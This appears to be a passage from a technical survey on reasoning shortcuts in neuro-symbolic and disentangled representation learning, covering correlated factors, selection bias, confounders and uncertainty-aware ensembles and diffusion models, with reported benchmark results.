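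The designer encodes the assumption in the rules for mixing variables from two images. For attributes such as colour and shape, the network takes each variable from one image or the other, so that the mixture has exactly one colour and one shape. For objects, it may take any selection of variables from the two images, since a scene can contain any set of objects. To handle both, the designer reserves some variables for attributes and the rest for objects.

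The method's average DCI scores over ten runs were 0.837 on Shapes3D, 0.365 on Cars3D and 0.458 on MPI3D, a set of images of a robotic arm. The best earlier methods in the comparison scored 0.723, 0.271 and 0.337. On the other metric, the FactorVAE score, it did worse on Cars3D, with 0.877 against 0.976. In simple rendered scenes where artistic style and objects varied together, it transferred the style correctly in 96.5% of cases, compared with 23.3% for the next best method, the decoder that adds separately drawn parts. The DCI score depended heavily on the mixing rule. In an ablation test on Shapes3D, using the object rule cut it from 0.887 to 0.127.

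The method can in principle handle correlated factors, because it assumes only that every combination of factor values can occur. For example, pedestrians may appear mostly at red lights, as long as some appear at green ones. If none do, a correct exchange of "pedestrian" produces a kind of scene that the image-generating model was never trained on, and the realism term may penalize the network for separating the concepts correctly. Strong correlation could have a similar but weaker effect.

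Recombination alone does not overcome the impossibility theorem. For example, two discs of brightness 0.841 with sizes 0.5 and 0.841 have scrambled coordinates (0.212, 0.274) and (0.421, 0.081). Combining the first disc's first coordinate with the second disc's second coordinate gives (0.212, 0.081), which decodes to a disc of size 0.74 and brightness 0.93. This disc is realistic, and encoding it returns the same coordinates, so neither loss term would penalize it. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee. The high scores must therefore depend partly on the network or the benchmark images, as the β-VAE's successes did.

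### Adding general knowledge about the concepts

Rules that don't mention the label can also narrow down the concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that red and green lights never occur together. An extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians would then break the rules whenever a pedestrian appears at a green light. A network that reads the whole scene could still output a red light alone for that scene. If the training data contain the six scenes that the new rule permits, five of them mean "stop", and $5^5 = 3{,}125$ remappings still fit. No such rule can be added for addition without changing what addition means.

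Hard rules are also dangerous when they are wrong, since a faulty traffic light can show red and green at once. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, from October 2026, makes unlikely combinations less probable instead of impossible. An ontology here is a list of general statements about how concepts fit together. Each combination $c$ receives the weight

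$$w(c) = \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_j \lambda_j v_j(c)\Big),$$

where $v_j(c)$ measures how badly $c$ violates statement $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the importance of that statement, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. Suppose the extractor is certain of a red light and gives a green light a probability of 0.5. With $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both 1, the combination of red and green has its weight cut to 0.37, and its probability falls from 50% to 27%.

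Training then maximises the share of the weighted probability that leads to the correct label. As the paper points out, once the extractor is certain of one combination, its weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Every deterministic shortcut therefore still fits perfectly, and the prior can steer training only before the network settles on one combination.

On digit addition, the steering made a large difference:

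| Method | Correct sums | Concept F1 of the network | Runs near the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, adapted | 52.6% | 0.215 | 0 of 10 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer, adapted | 98.5% | 0.213 | 0 of 10 |
| The same ontology as hard rules | 98.7% | 0.267 | 0 of 10 |
| Soft ontology prior | 98.8% | 0.498 | 9 of 10 |

The last column makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it counts runs after the symbolic part has used the prior to choose the most probable concepts for the predicted label. This step raises the average F1 score from 0.498, for the network alone, to 0.915. Anyone who reused the network under different rules would get its less accurate concepts.

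Nearly all of the gain came from one statement about the order of the left and right digits. Without it, concept F1 fell to 0.260, close to the 0.222 of an empty ontology. The researchers had built this order into the data, and ordinary pairs of digits don't have one. A shared network that reads one digit at a time also cannot make the error of swapping left and right. Bortolotti and colleagues' concept bottleneck model read the digits that way and scored 0.99 on concepts without being given the rule. The scores near 0.21 are therefore evidence about predictors that can confuse the two positions, not about digit addition in general. The adapted DeepProbLog also got almost half of the sums wrong, so poor training, rather than a shortcut, explains part of its low score.

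The gain was smaller on a version of the BDD-OIA driving data with six concepts, where no built-in order was available. The soft prior reached a concept F1 of 0.362, against 0.330 for the best alternatives and 0.456 with full concept labels. Label accuracy was about 77% for every method. On digit addition, randomly deleting statements from the ontology gradually lowered the concept scores. Adding a false statement that favoured a shortcut did more harm, because it shifted the reported concepts towards that shortcut.

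## Checking the training data for selection bias and missing combinations

Every inductive bias depends on an assumption about the data, and data collection can make that assumption false. It can correlate two concepts that are independent in the real world, leave out some combinations of concepts, or pair a label with the same irrelevant detail in every image. These problems need different checks, and collecting more data fixes only some of them.

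### How collection alone ties concepts together

Suppose red lights and pedestrians are independent and each appears in half of all street scenes, so the four combinations are equally common. To save storage, engineers set the camera to keep an image only when the driver brakes, which happens whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. Scenes with neither never reach the training set, and each of the other three combinations makes up a third of it.

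Each concept now appears in two thirds of the images, and both appear together in one third. Their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\tfrac13 - \left(\tfrac23\right)^2}{\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac13} = -\frac12 .$$

Red lights and pedestrians are unrelated on the street. In the saved images, however, a scene without a red light always has a pedestrian, because otherwise the driver would not have braked. Statisticians call this form of selection bias Berkson's paradox.

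A training objective that rewards independent outputs now scores an extractor that has lost a concept above the correct one. If the network treats all images of one combination alike, each output that varies fires in one third or two thirds of the images. Two independent outputs would then have to fire together in 1/9, 2/9 or 4/9 of the images. Three equal groups cannot produce any of those fractions, so the outputs can be independent only if at least one of them is constant, for example if "pedestrian" always fires.

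When factors are continuous, a model can learn the wrong ones without losing any information. For example, if two standard Gaussian factors have a correlation of −0.5, their sum and difference are independent, with variances of 1 and 3. A method that looks for independent coordinates will store the sum and difference instead of the original factors.

### Training on correlated factors

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that a variational autoencoder has this preference built in, then trained 4,260 models to measure how much it matters.

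Their proposition concerns a model whose latent variables are independent and have a fixed distribution. The true factors are not independent, but a smooth invertible function with a smooth inverse maps their distribution to the model's. Under these conditions, a model can match the distribution of the images exactly only if its representation is entangled. If each coordinate depended on a single factor, independent coordinates would imply independent factors, and the model would generate combinations of factors that are rare in the data too often.

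For two correlated Gaussian factors, the best disentangled model falls short of the best possible log-likelihood by

$$-\tfrac12 \ln(1-\rho^2)$$

per image. That is about 0.14 for a correlation of −0.5 and 0.83 for a correlation of 0.9. In the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, the disentangled and entangled solutions fitted equally well. Here the disentangled one fits worse, and a larger data set only makes the difference clearer.

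The proposition does not cover yes-or-no concepts, because a smooth function cannot turn them into Gaussian variables, although the braking example leads to a similar failure. A model that could learn the correlation between its latent variables would avoid the penalty. The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that each image determines its factors. If every image were blank, for example, a disentangled model would fit perfectly well.

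Real training has other biases that might outweigh this one, so Träuble and colleagues trained the six methods from the 2019 study on altered versions of three image sets. In each version they correlated one pair of factors, such as the size of an object and the viewing angle. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, they drew values with probability

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1-c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

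At $\sigma = 0.2$, opposite extremes are about 0.0004% as likely as equal values, and at $\sigma = 0.7$ they are 36% as likely. Each of the 16 settings had 180 models, for a total of 2,880.

On strongly correlated images, a typical model used one coordinate for size and angle changing together and another for departures from that pattern, much like the sum and difference above. To measure this, the researchers trained decision trees to predict the factors from the coordinates and recorded how heavily the trees relied on each coordinate. They then removed links between factors and coordinates that were weaker than a threshold, which they gradually raised. A pair's entanglement score is the highest threshold at which shared coordinates still connect the two factors.

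| Pair of factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two joints of a robotic arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
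| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and modest on the other two datasets, where the methods separated the factors less well to begin with. Weak correlation did little damage, which is consistent with its small likelihood penalty.

Averaged over all factors, none of the usual disentanglement metrics showed a clear trend as the correlation grew. When the researchers scored only the two correlated factors, DCI revealed the entanglement, but the other metrics showed little or nothing. Computing DCI for a suspected pair alone is therefore a better check than averaging over all factors.

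An engineer can find suspect pairs of concepts by labeling a random sample of training images and tabulating each pair. With 200 images, a correlation of −0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. Repeating the tabulation on unfiltered footage, such as one frame every few minutes, shows which correlations exist on the street and which come from how the images were collected.

### Repairing the representation with labels or pairs

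The entangled models still contained the information about size and angle. One of them could reconstruct combinations of the two that were practically absent from its training data, and its encodings of these new images continued the pattern of its encodings of the training images. The coordinates were rotated rather than scrambled, so a small correction could align them with size and angle.

The correction uses a few images with labels for the two correlated factors. It finds the two coordinates that matter most for these factors, fits a linear regression from the coordinates to the factors, and replaces the coordinates with the predictions. On Shapes3D at $\sigma = 0.2$, 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 reduced it only to 0.15, still above the 0.07 of the other pairs. At $\sigma = 0.4$, 100 labelled images reduced it from 0.26 to 0.10.

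Linear regression fails if the entanglement spreads over more than two coordinates or if a factor, such as colour, has no natural order. For such cases, Träuble and colleagues used a small neural network with 1,000 labels. It reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. They drew the labelled images evenly from all combinations, so anyone using the method would have to find images of the rare combinations.

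Training on pairs of images worked better. A further 360 models were trained on pairs that differed in one factor. The pairs respected the correlation, so a correlated factor usually changed only slightly between the two images. These models often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation was. Another 1,020 models did similarly well when trained on pairs from simulated interventions that could break the correlation. But here too, the researchers built the pairs from known factor values, so natural video may be harder.

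In theory, pairs also solve the braking example. An extractor that keeps the three scenes distinct can assign them to output combinations in 24 ways. Suppose the data pair "red light" with "both" and "pedestrian" with "both", so that each pair differs in one concept. If exactly one output must change in each pair, only eight assignments remain, and all eight are disentangled. A few concept labels can then determine which concept each output represents and what its values mean.

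### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Another remedy is to stop asking for independence. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, assume only that the support is factorised, which means that any value of one factor can occur with any value of another, however rarely:

$$\mathcal{S}(p(z)) = \mathcal{S}(p(z_1)) \times \dots \times \mathcal{S}(p(z_k)).$$

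Cows stand mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. The recombination method of Jung et al. (2025) relies on such unusual combinations being possible.

The training penalty compares the combinations of coordinate values in a batch of images with those that could have occurred. For each pair of coordinates, the program forms every combination of the values in the batch and measures the distance from each combination to the nearest real image's values. The penalty is the sum of the largest distances for each pair. A reconstruction loss stops the network from reducing the penalty to zero by giving every image the same coordinates.

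Suppose the discs from earlier fill the whole unit square of sizes and brightnesses, but unevenly, so that size and brightness are correlated. Storing size and brightness gives a penalty close to zero when the batch is large. Storing their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, turns the square into a diamond. The corners of the box around that diamond are 0.5 away from the nearest disc, so the penalty is about 0.5. The curved scramblings from the impossibility theorem also fill the square, so their penalty would still be close to zero. Roth and colleagues accept this and rely on the autoencoder's own biases to avoid such scramblings.

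More than 20,000 models were trained on correlated images, and their DCI was measured on uncorrelated ones. The table gives the median DCI, as a percentage, for a β-VAE without and with the penalty.

| Correlation in training | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 → 91.2 | 32.2 → 49.9 | 25.6 → 32.8 |
| One pair of factors | 71.6 → 80.9 | 9.5 → 19.7 | 20.5 → 28.4 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 → 67.6 | 7.5 → 17.3 | 23.6 → 28.0 |
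| Three pairs | 37.1 → 47.9 | – | 11.6 → 14.3 |
| One factor with all the others | 38.0 → 63.5 | 11.4 → 15.8 | 11.8 → 16.1 |

The penalty helped every time, but most scores stayed low under strong correlation, perhaps partly because the assumption failed in practice. For the correlated pairs, $\sigma$ was 0.1, which makes opposite extremes about $10^{-22}$ times as likely as equal values, so no training set would contain them.

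The method helps less with yes-or-no concepts. If all four combinations of red light and pedestrian occur, each of the 24 ways to assign them to different outputs has full support, including the 16 that mix the concepts, so the penalty neither favours nor discourages the correct assignment. In the braking data, the correct extractor incurs a penalty of 1 because the combination with neither concept is missing. Rare combinations cause a milder version of this problem. If 1% of the images showed neither concept, fewer than half of all batches of 64 would include such an image.

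### Combinations that never occur

A correlation between concepts makes some combinations too common in the training data and others too rare. An engineer can partly correct this by giving more weight to images of the rare combinations, but this cannot help with a combination that is missing entirely, because there are no images of it to weight.

Marconato and colleagues point out that a model that gets every concept right on its training distribution may still get concepts wrong in combinations missing from the training data. Guarantees that bound the concept error on the training distribution do not cover those combinations. This problem does not arise if the training data contain every combination and the model is right on all of them.

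The table of concept pairs also shows which combinations are missing. The 21 concepts of BDD-OIA have far too many full combinations to check, but they form only 210 pairs with four cells each, or 840 cells. When a combination does not appear in $n$ random images, its true frequency is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 300 images are enough to say that it occurs in less than 1% of the data, but not that it never occurs. Even if every cell is filled, a combination of three concepts can still be missing, so any larger combinations that the rule depends on are worth checking separately.

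Whether a missing combination does harm depends on the model. An engineer can test this by removing a combination that the data contain, training the model without it, and checking how the model performs on it. The concept bottleneck model that Bortolotti and colleagues trained without even–odd pairs failed such a test almost completely. The autoencoder that redrew unseen combinations of size and angle did much better, but it only had to continue a smooth pattern, and a table of learned rules has no such pattern.

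### Confounders outside the rule

Even when a data set contains every combination of the concepts in the true rule, a confounder can mislead the model. A confounder here is a feature that accompanies a label throughout the training data but plays no part in the true rule. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduces two data sets for studying this problem. They are called CLEVR-Hans, after the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

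The CLEVR-Hans images are rendered scenes of simple objects. In CLEVR-Hans3, the smaller data set, a scene belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is grey in every training and validation image of that class, but its colour is random in the test images. Class 2 requires a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is also always metal in the training and validation images, but not in the test images. Class 3 has no confounder. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of which are confounded.

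The neuro-symbolic model in the experiment used a concept extractor already trained on labels for shape, size, material and colour. A second network learned to predict the class from those concepts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Hans3, validation | Hans3, test | Hans7, validation | Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
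| Neuro-symbolic model after correction | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

The uncorrected neuro-symbolic model classified only 53% of class 1 images in CLEVR-Hans3 correctly. Its extractor could distinguish grey from cube, so most of the errors came from the learned rule, which depended on grey.

To correct the model, the researchers computed how much each attribute of each object contributed to a prediction, and penalised contributions that disagreed with the true class rule. They simulated the human feedback. Marking the relevant image regions for the convolutional network barely helped on CLEVR-Hans3 (70.8%), because the cube's grey colour and its shape occupy the same pixels.

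A single instruction never to use grey raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%, but raised overall accuracy only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Overall accuracy is the average of three classes, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Banning an attribute outright can evidently lower accuracy on other classes, although the results varied a good deal between runs.

The validation images came from the same confounded collection as the training images, so they did not reveal the confounder. Checking for one requires a test set in which the suspected feature varies freely. To find suspects, an engineer can tabulate the labels and concepts against features the rule does not mention, such as weather, location or camera model. This check is still needed when the rule is fixed. If every pedestrian in the training images is on a zebra crossing, the "pedestrian" output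 may detect the crossing instead.

### Concept values that the labels barely test

Even with complete data and no shortcuts, a network can learn some concept values much more slowly than others. *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2024) traces this to the rule that determines the label from the concepts. In the paper's main example, one network reads two digits and the label is the larger of the two.

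If all ten digits are equally common, 0 is the hardest to learn and 9 the easiest. Reading every 0 as a 1 gives a wrong label only when both digits are 0, which happens in 1% of examples, while reading every 9 as an 8 gives a wrong label in 19%.

Balancing the labels reverses the order. For each label to make up a tenth of the data, a pair of zeros must occur with probability 0.1, so zeros must make up $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 32\%$ of the digits. Nines then make up 5%. Wang and colleagues found that zero becomes the easiest digit. The following original calculation gives the share of wrong labels when the network misreads a random 10% of one digit and reads the others correctly.

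| Mistake | Uniform digits | Uniform labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 read as 1 | 0.19% | 1.90% |
| 1 read as 0 | 0.21% | 0.85% |
| 9 read as 8 | 1.81% | 0.98% |

A mistake that rarely changes the label produces little training signal. Balancing the labels therefore leaves different digits poorly tested than balancing the digits does.

Wang and colleagues estimate the digit frequencies without concept labels. They use the task labels to set up equations like $r_0^2 = 0.1$, where $r_0$ is the share of zeros, and solve for the frequencies. They then give the training images provisional digit labels that fit both the rule and the estimated frequencies. The estimate assumes that the digits in an example are independent, so a selection effect like the one in the braking data would distort it.

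When the label was the largest of three digits, all digits were equally common and there were 3,000 training examples, this method raised average accuracy on the digits from 84.2% to 96.1%. With five digits, accuracy stayed at 59.9%. Each figure is the average of only three runs, some of which differed widely. Five zeros occur together once in 100,000 examples, so a set of 3,000 will almost certainly have no examples of this combination, rather than just a few. The network can then read every 0 as a 1 without getting any training label wrong.

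### When more data helps

Collecting more images in the same way makes the estimated frequencies more precise and eventually captures rare combinations, but not combinations that the collection method excludes. A million more braking images would not include a scene with neither a red light nor a pedestrian, but a few thousand frames saved at random times would include many.

New combinations help only if their labels under the rule contradict a wrong reading of the concepts, as those of the two extra sums did in the small addition task. They cannot rule out a wrong reading that comes from a symmetry of the rule itself, such as swapping red lights with pedestrians in the driving task.

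Before collecting more data, an engineer can count the shortcuts for the combinations in the data and again for all possible combinations. If the second count is zero, collecting the missing combinations is enough to remove the shortcuts. Otherwise, removing the remaining ones requires concept labels, pairs, another task or a restriction on the network.

Missing combinations may be worth collecting even if they remove few shortcuts. In the driving task, adding images of a pedestrian at a green light removes only an eighth of the shortcuts, but those are the ones that would make the car drive at the pedestrian.

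## Testing the learned concepts and measuring the remaining doubt

Counting shortcuts and checking the data show which wrong concepts a model could learn, but neither these methods nor label accuracy can show which ones a particular model has learned. An engineer with concept labels for some test images can check the concepts directly. Without such labels, the best evidence comes from testing the model on new combinations of concepts and new rules, and from comparing several models trained on the same data.

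### Tests that use concept labels

The simplest test is to measure the accuracy of each concept separately. An average over the 21 concepts in the BDD-OIA driving data could look good even if the model never detected a pedestrian. A confusion matrix also shows which concepts the model predicts instead of the correct ones. The matrix below is for the extractor whose "red light" output fires for a red light or a pedestrian, and whose "pedestrian" output never fires. Each row covers one true scene and gives the share of its images that receive each answer.

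| True scene | Reported: neither | Reported: red light | Reported: pedestrian | Reported: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, summarise such a matrix by its concept collapse,

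$$\mathrm{Cls} = 1 - \frac{p}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of columns and $p$ is the number of columns with at least one non-zero entry. This extractor uses two of the four columns, so its collapse is 0.5.

The extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians has a matrix with a 1 in the "pedestrian" column for red lights and a 1 in the "red light" column for pedestrians. It uses all four columns, so its collapse is 0. Yet if the four scenes are equally common, both extractors report the right combination in half of the images. Collapse helps distinguish merged concepts from swapped ones, which renaming can repair, but it can't replace accuracy.

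The formula also counts a column as used if the model outputs that value even once. Two stray outputs in 10,000 images, one "pedestrian" and one "both", would lower the first extractor's collapse from 0.5 to 0, so it helps to check the matrix itself.

The 2024 paper tested five kinds of model on its benchmark suite, rsbench, with ten random seeds each. The table gives average F1 scores and collapse for MNIST-EvenOdd and for a puzzle in which the model decides whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern.

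| Model | Digits: labels | Digits: concepts | Digits: collapse | Shapes: labels | Shapes: concepts | Shapes: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
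| CLIP, a pretrained image model | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

DeepProbLog predicted the sums well but got almost all the digits wrong. On the shapes, Logic Tensor Networks showed no collapse but had a concept score of only 0.35. The bottleneck model learned the concepts best, but it was also the only model given concept labels (100 examples covering four of the digits, and 20 for the shapes). The last two models have no concept outputs, so the researchers searched their internal activity for directions that correspond to each concept. This method can add noise and make collapse look lower than it is.

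### New combinations and changed rules

A shortcut relies on errors that cancel out on the training examples but often don't on new ones. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) compared several predictors on MNIST-Half, which trains on only a few sums of the digits 0 to 4. DeepProbLog got 98% of the familiar kinds of sum right but only 6% of the others, while its accuracy on the digits barely changed, from 43% to 39%. Testing on new sums therefore revealed poorly learned concepts that accuracy on the familiar sums had hidden, and this test needs labels only for the sums.

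Changing the rule is a similar test. rsbench includes SDD-OIA, a set of computer-rendered traffic scenes with the same concepts as BDD-OIA. Its generator lets researchers choose which combinations appear. Bortolotti and colleagues trained models on the normal traffic rules and tested them on the rules for an ambulance in an emergency.

| Model | Concept F1 | Label F1, normal rules | Label F1, ambulance rules |
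|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Every model did worse under the new rules, but the size of the drop does not track concept quality. CLIP had the lowest concept score and the smallest drop. The comparison is easiest to interpret for the first two models, because an engineer can replace their rules without changing the extractor. The new rules would always give the right action if the concepts were correct, so errors point to the extractor. The other three models learn how to derive the label, and an engineer cannot simply replace that part of the network with a new rule.

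A new rule reveals a confusion only if it treats the confused concepts differently. The ambulance rule exposes a swap of pedestrians and red lights, but not a confusion between light colours. For a small task, an engineer can list the shortcuts that fit the training rule and choose a test rule that makes the dangerous ones fail.

### Comparing models trained on the same task

Without concept labels, an engineer can train several models to high label accuracy and check whether their extractors agree. For a network that reads each digit separately, the training sums of MNIST-Half (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4) allow the correct assignment and two shortcuts:

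| Digit in the image | Model A (correct) | Model B | Model C | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.58 bits |

The last column averages the three models' predictions and computes the entropy of the result. It is the measure that Marconato and colleagues suggest in their survey, and for $r$ models it is

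$$H\left(\frac1r\sum_{j=1}^r p_j(C\mid x)\right).$$

Disagreement between the models is high exactly where the data do not determine the digit. Their predictions also differ on sums outside the training set. Given two images of a 2, they output 4, 6 and 8, so we can tell without a label that at least two of them are wrong.

This test can prove that shortcuts exist but can't rule them out. If a task has no shortcuts, models that fit it perfectly must agree, so disagreement between such models proves that it has some. But models can also agree because they learned the same shortcut. In the earlier experiment with three training sums and a single possible shortcut, ten runs of the semantic loss got nearly every digit wrong. They must have made the same mistakes, so comparing them would not have revealed the shortcut.

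### An ensemble that looks for disagreement

Models trained separately may end in the same shortcut by chance. The method called bears, which Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, rewards each new model for disagreeing with the earlier ones. It trains the extractors one after another. Extractor number $t$ maximises

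$$\log p_t(y\mid x) + \gamma_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t(C\mid x)\,\|\,\bar p(C\mid x)\big) + \gamma_2 H\big(p_t(C\mid x)\big),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction of the first $t$ extractors. The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards concepts that differ from the average, and the third discourages certainty. The finished predictor uses the average of all the extractors. In the driving task, one extractor might report every pedestrian as a red light and another might report every red light as a pedestrian. Their average is then unsure about both but sure about green lights. If each extractor gets the labels right, so does the average.

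Marconato and colleagues proved that a large enough ensemble can express the greatest doubt compatible with correct labels. In the worst case, the ensemble needs one member for every remapping that keeps the labels correct. That would be 823,543 extractors for the driving task, whereas they used five to ten.

To test whether the doubt was justified, they measured the expected calibration error. This metric groups predictions by the model's confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences. A group with 90% confidence and 40% accuracy has a difference of 0.5. The table gives the calibration errors for concepts when DeepProbLog supplied the logic.

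| Test | DeepProbLog alone | Standard ensemble | bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, familiar sums | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| MNIST-Half, other sums | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| BDD-OIA, all concepts jointly | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| BDD-OIA, concepts for driving on or stopping | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| BDD-OIA, concepts for turning right | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| BDD-OIA, concepts for turning left | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

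DeepProbLog's calibration error for the *labels* on familiar sums was only 0.02. Its high confidence in the sums was justified, so that confidence did not reveal that the digits were wrong. With bears, the error rose to 0.09, a small drawback given the improvement in the concepts.

On MNIST-Half, bears gave uncertain predictions for every digit except 0, which the paper describes as the only digit that the data determine. For a network that reads each digit separately, the data also determine 1, because 0 + 1 = 1. The ensemble left concept accuracy about the same in the later comparison by van Krieken and colleagues, where DeepProbLog classified 42.8% of the digits correctly alone and 43.3% with bears.

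### Why independent concepts cannot express this doubt

Most predictors give each concept its own probability and treat the concepts as independent given the image, which makes the logic much faster to compute. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) shows a drawback of this assumption in the XOR task. Suppose the images show a 1 and a 0. The label is 1, and the data fit the true reading, (1, 0), and the swapped one, (0, 1), equally well. A model that reflected this uncertainty would give each reading a probability of 0.5.

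A model with independent concepts can only represent this by giving each digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 1. But then all four pairs have probability 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong label, so half of the probability is on the wrong answer. Training penalises that, so the model has to give one reading most of the probability. In 20 runs, every model learned to predict the labels, but 11 learned the swapped digits with high confidence.

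The driving task has the same problem. When a pedestrian steps out at a green light, an independent model that is evenly unsure between "red light" and "pedestrian" assigns a probability of 0.25 to there being no red light and no pedestrian, and therefore, since the light is green, to "go". The bears ensemble avoids this problem because each member uses one reading, and an average of independent models need not be independent.

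The paper proves that the limit is general. A set of fitting remappings may assign different combinations of concept values to the same scene. An independent model can spread its probability over exactly those combinations only if they fix the values of some concepts and leave all the others completely free. It can express every possible weighting of them only if there are at most two per scene and these differ in a single concept. A rule that ignores one concept altogether would meet this condition, but few useful rules do that. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) had already proved that the usual training losses push independent models towards overconfidence.

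Håkan Karlsson Faronius and Pedro Zuidberg Dos Martires objected in 2025 that independence is not a problem in typical tasks, and that a more expressive model learned worse concepts. In their test task, the label is 0 only when both digits are 1, so an independent model has no shortcuts. Van Krieken and colleagues repeated this task alongside XOR, comparing the usual loss with one that rewards an even split over all the combinations that give the correct label. The figures are percentages.

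| Network and loss | XOR: label accuracy | XOR: concept calibration error | No shortcuts: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual loss | 99.8 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Independent, even-split loss | 51.5 | 28.7 | 46.3 |
| One output per pair, usual loss | 99.7 | 45.0 | 69.3 |
| One output per pair, even-split loss | 99.7 | 6.6 | 75.7 |
| One digit after the other, usual loss | 99.9 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
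| One digit after the other, even-split loss | 99.9 | 10.2 | 88.8 |

The objection holds for its own task, where the independent model is hard to improve on. A network with one output per pair treats (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) as unrelated categories with the same label, so it cannot tell them apart. On XOR, however, only the more expressive networks trained with the even-split loss produced both correct labels and well-calibrated concepts. The last row is the best compromise, but on the task without shortcuts, the even-split loss lowered concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8% and raised the calibration error to 15%, because it made the model unsure about digits that the data do determine.

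### A diffusion model for concepts

NeSyDM, the method in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, trains a single extractor that can represent dependent concepts, whereas an ensemble requires several extractors. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them gradually. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts from the image and the concepts already revealed. In the XOR example, it could reveal the first digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose the opposite value for the second. Each reading then has a probability of 0.5, and the pairs that give the wrong label have a probability of 0.

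Each step still treats the hidden concepts as independent, so the method can reuse the fast logic of earlier predictors. To predict a label, it draws many complete sets of concepts, applies the rule to each and takes the most common result. Training rewards correct labels, the recovery of hidden concepts and a spread over several concept combinations.

Van Krieken and colleagues compared NeSyDM with DeepProbLog alone and with DeepProbLog combined with bears. The table gives percentages averaged over ten seeds. The digit rows use the better calibrated of two NeSyDM variants.

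| Measure | DeepProbLog | With bears | NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half: concept accuracy | 42.8 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| MNIST-Half: concept calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| MNIST-Half: labels of unfamiliar sums | 5.8 | 6.3 | 28.3 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd: concept accuracy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd: concept calibration error | 81.0 | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| BDD-OIA: concept F1 | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
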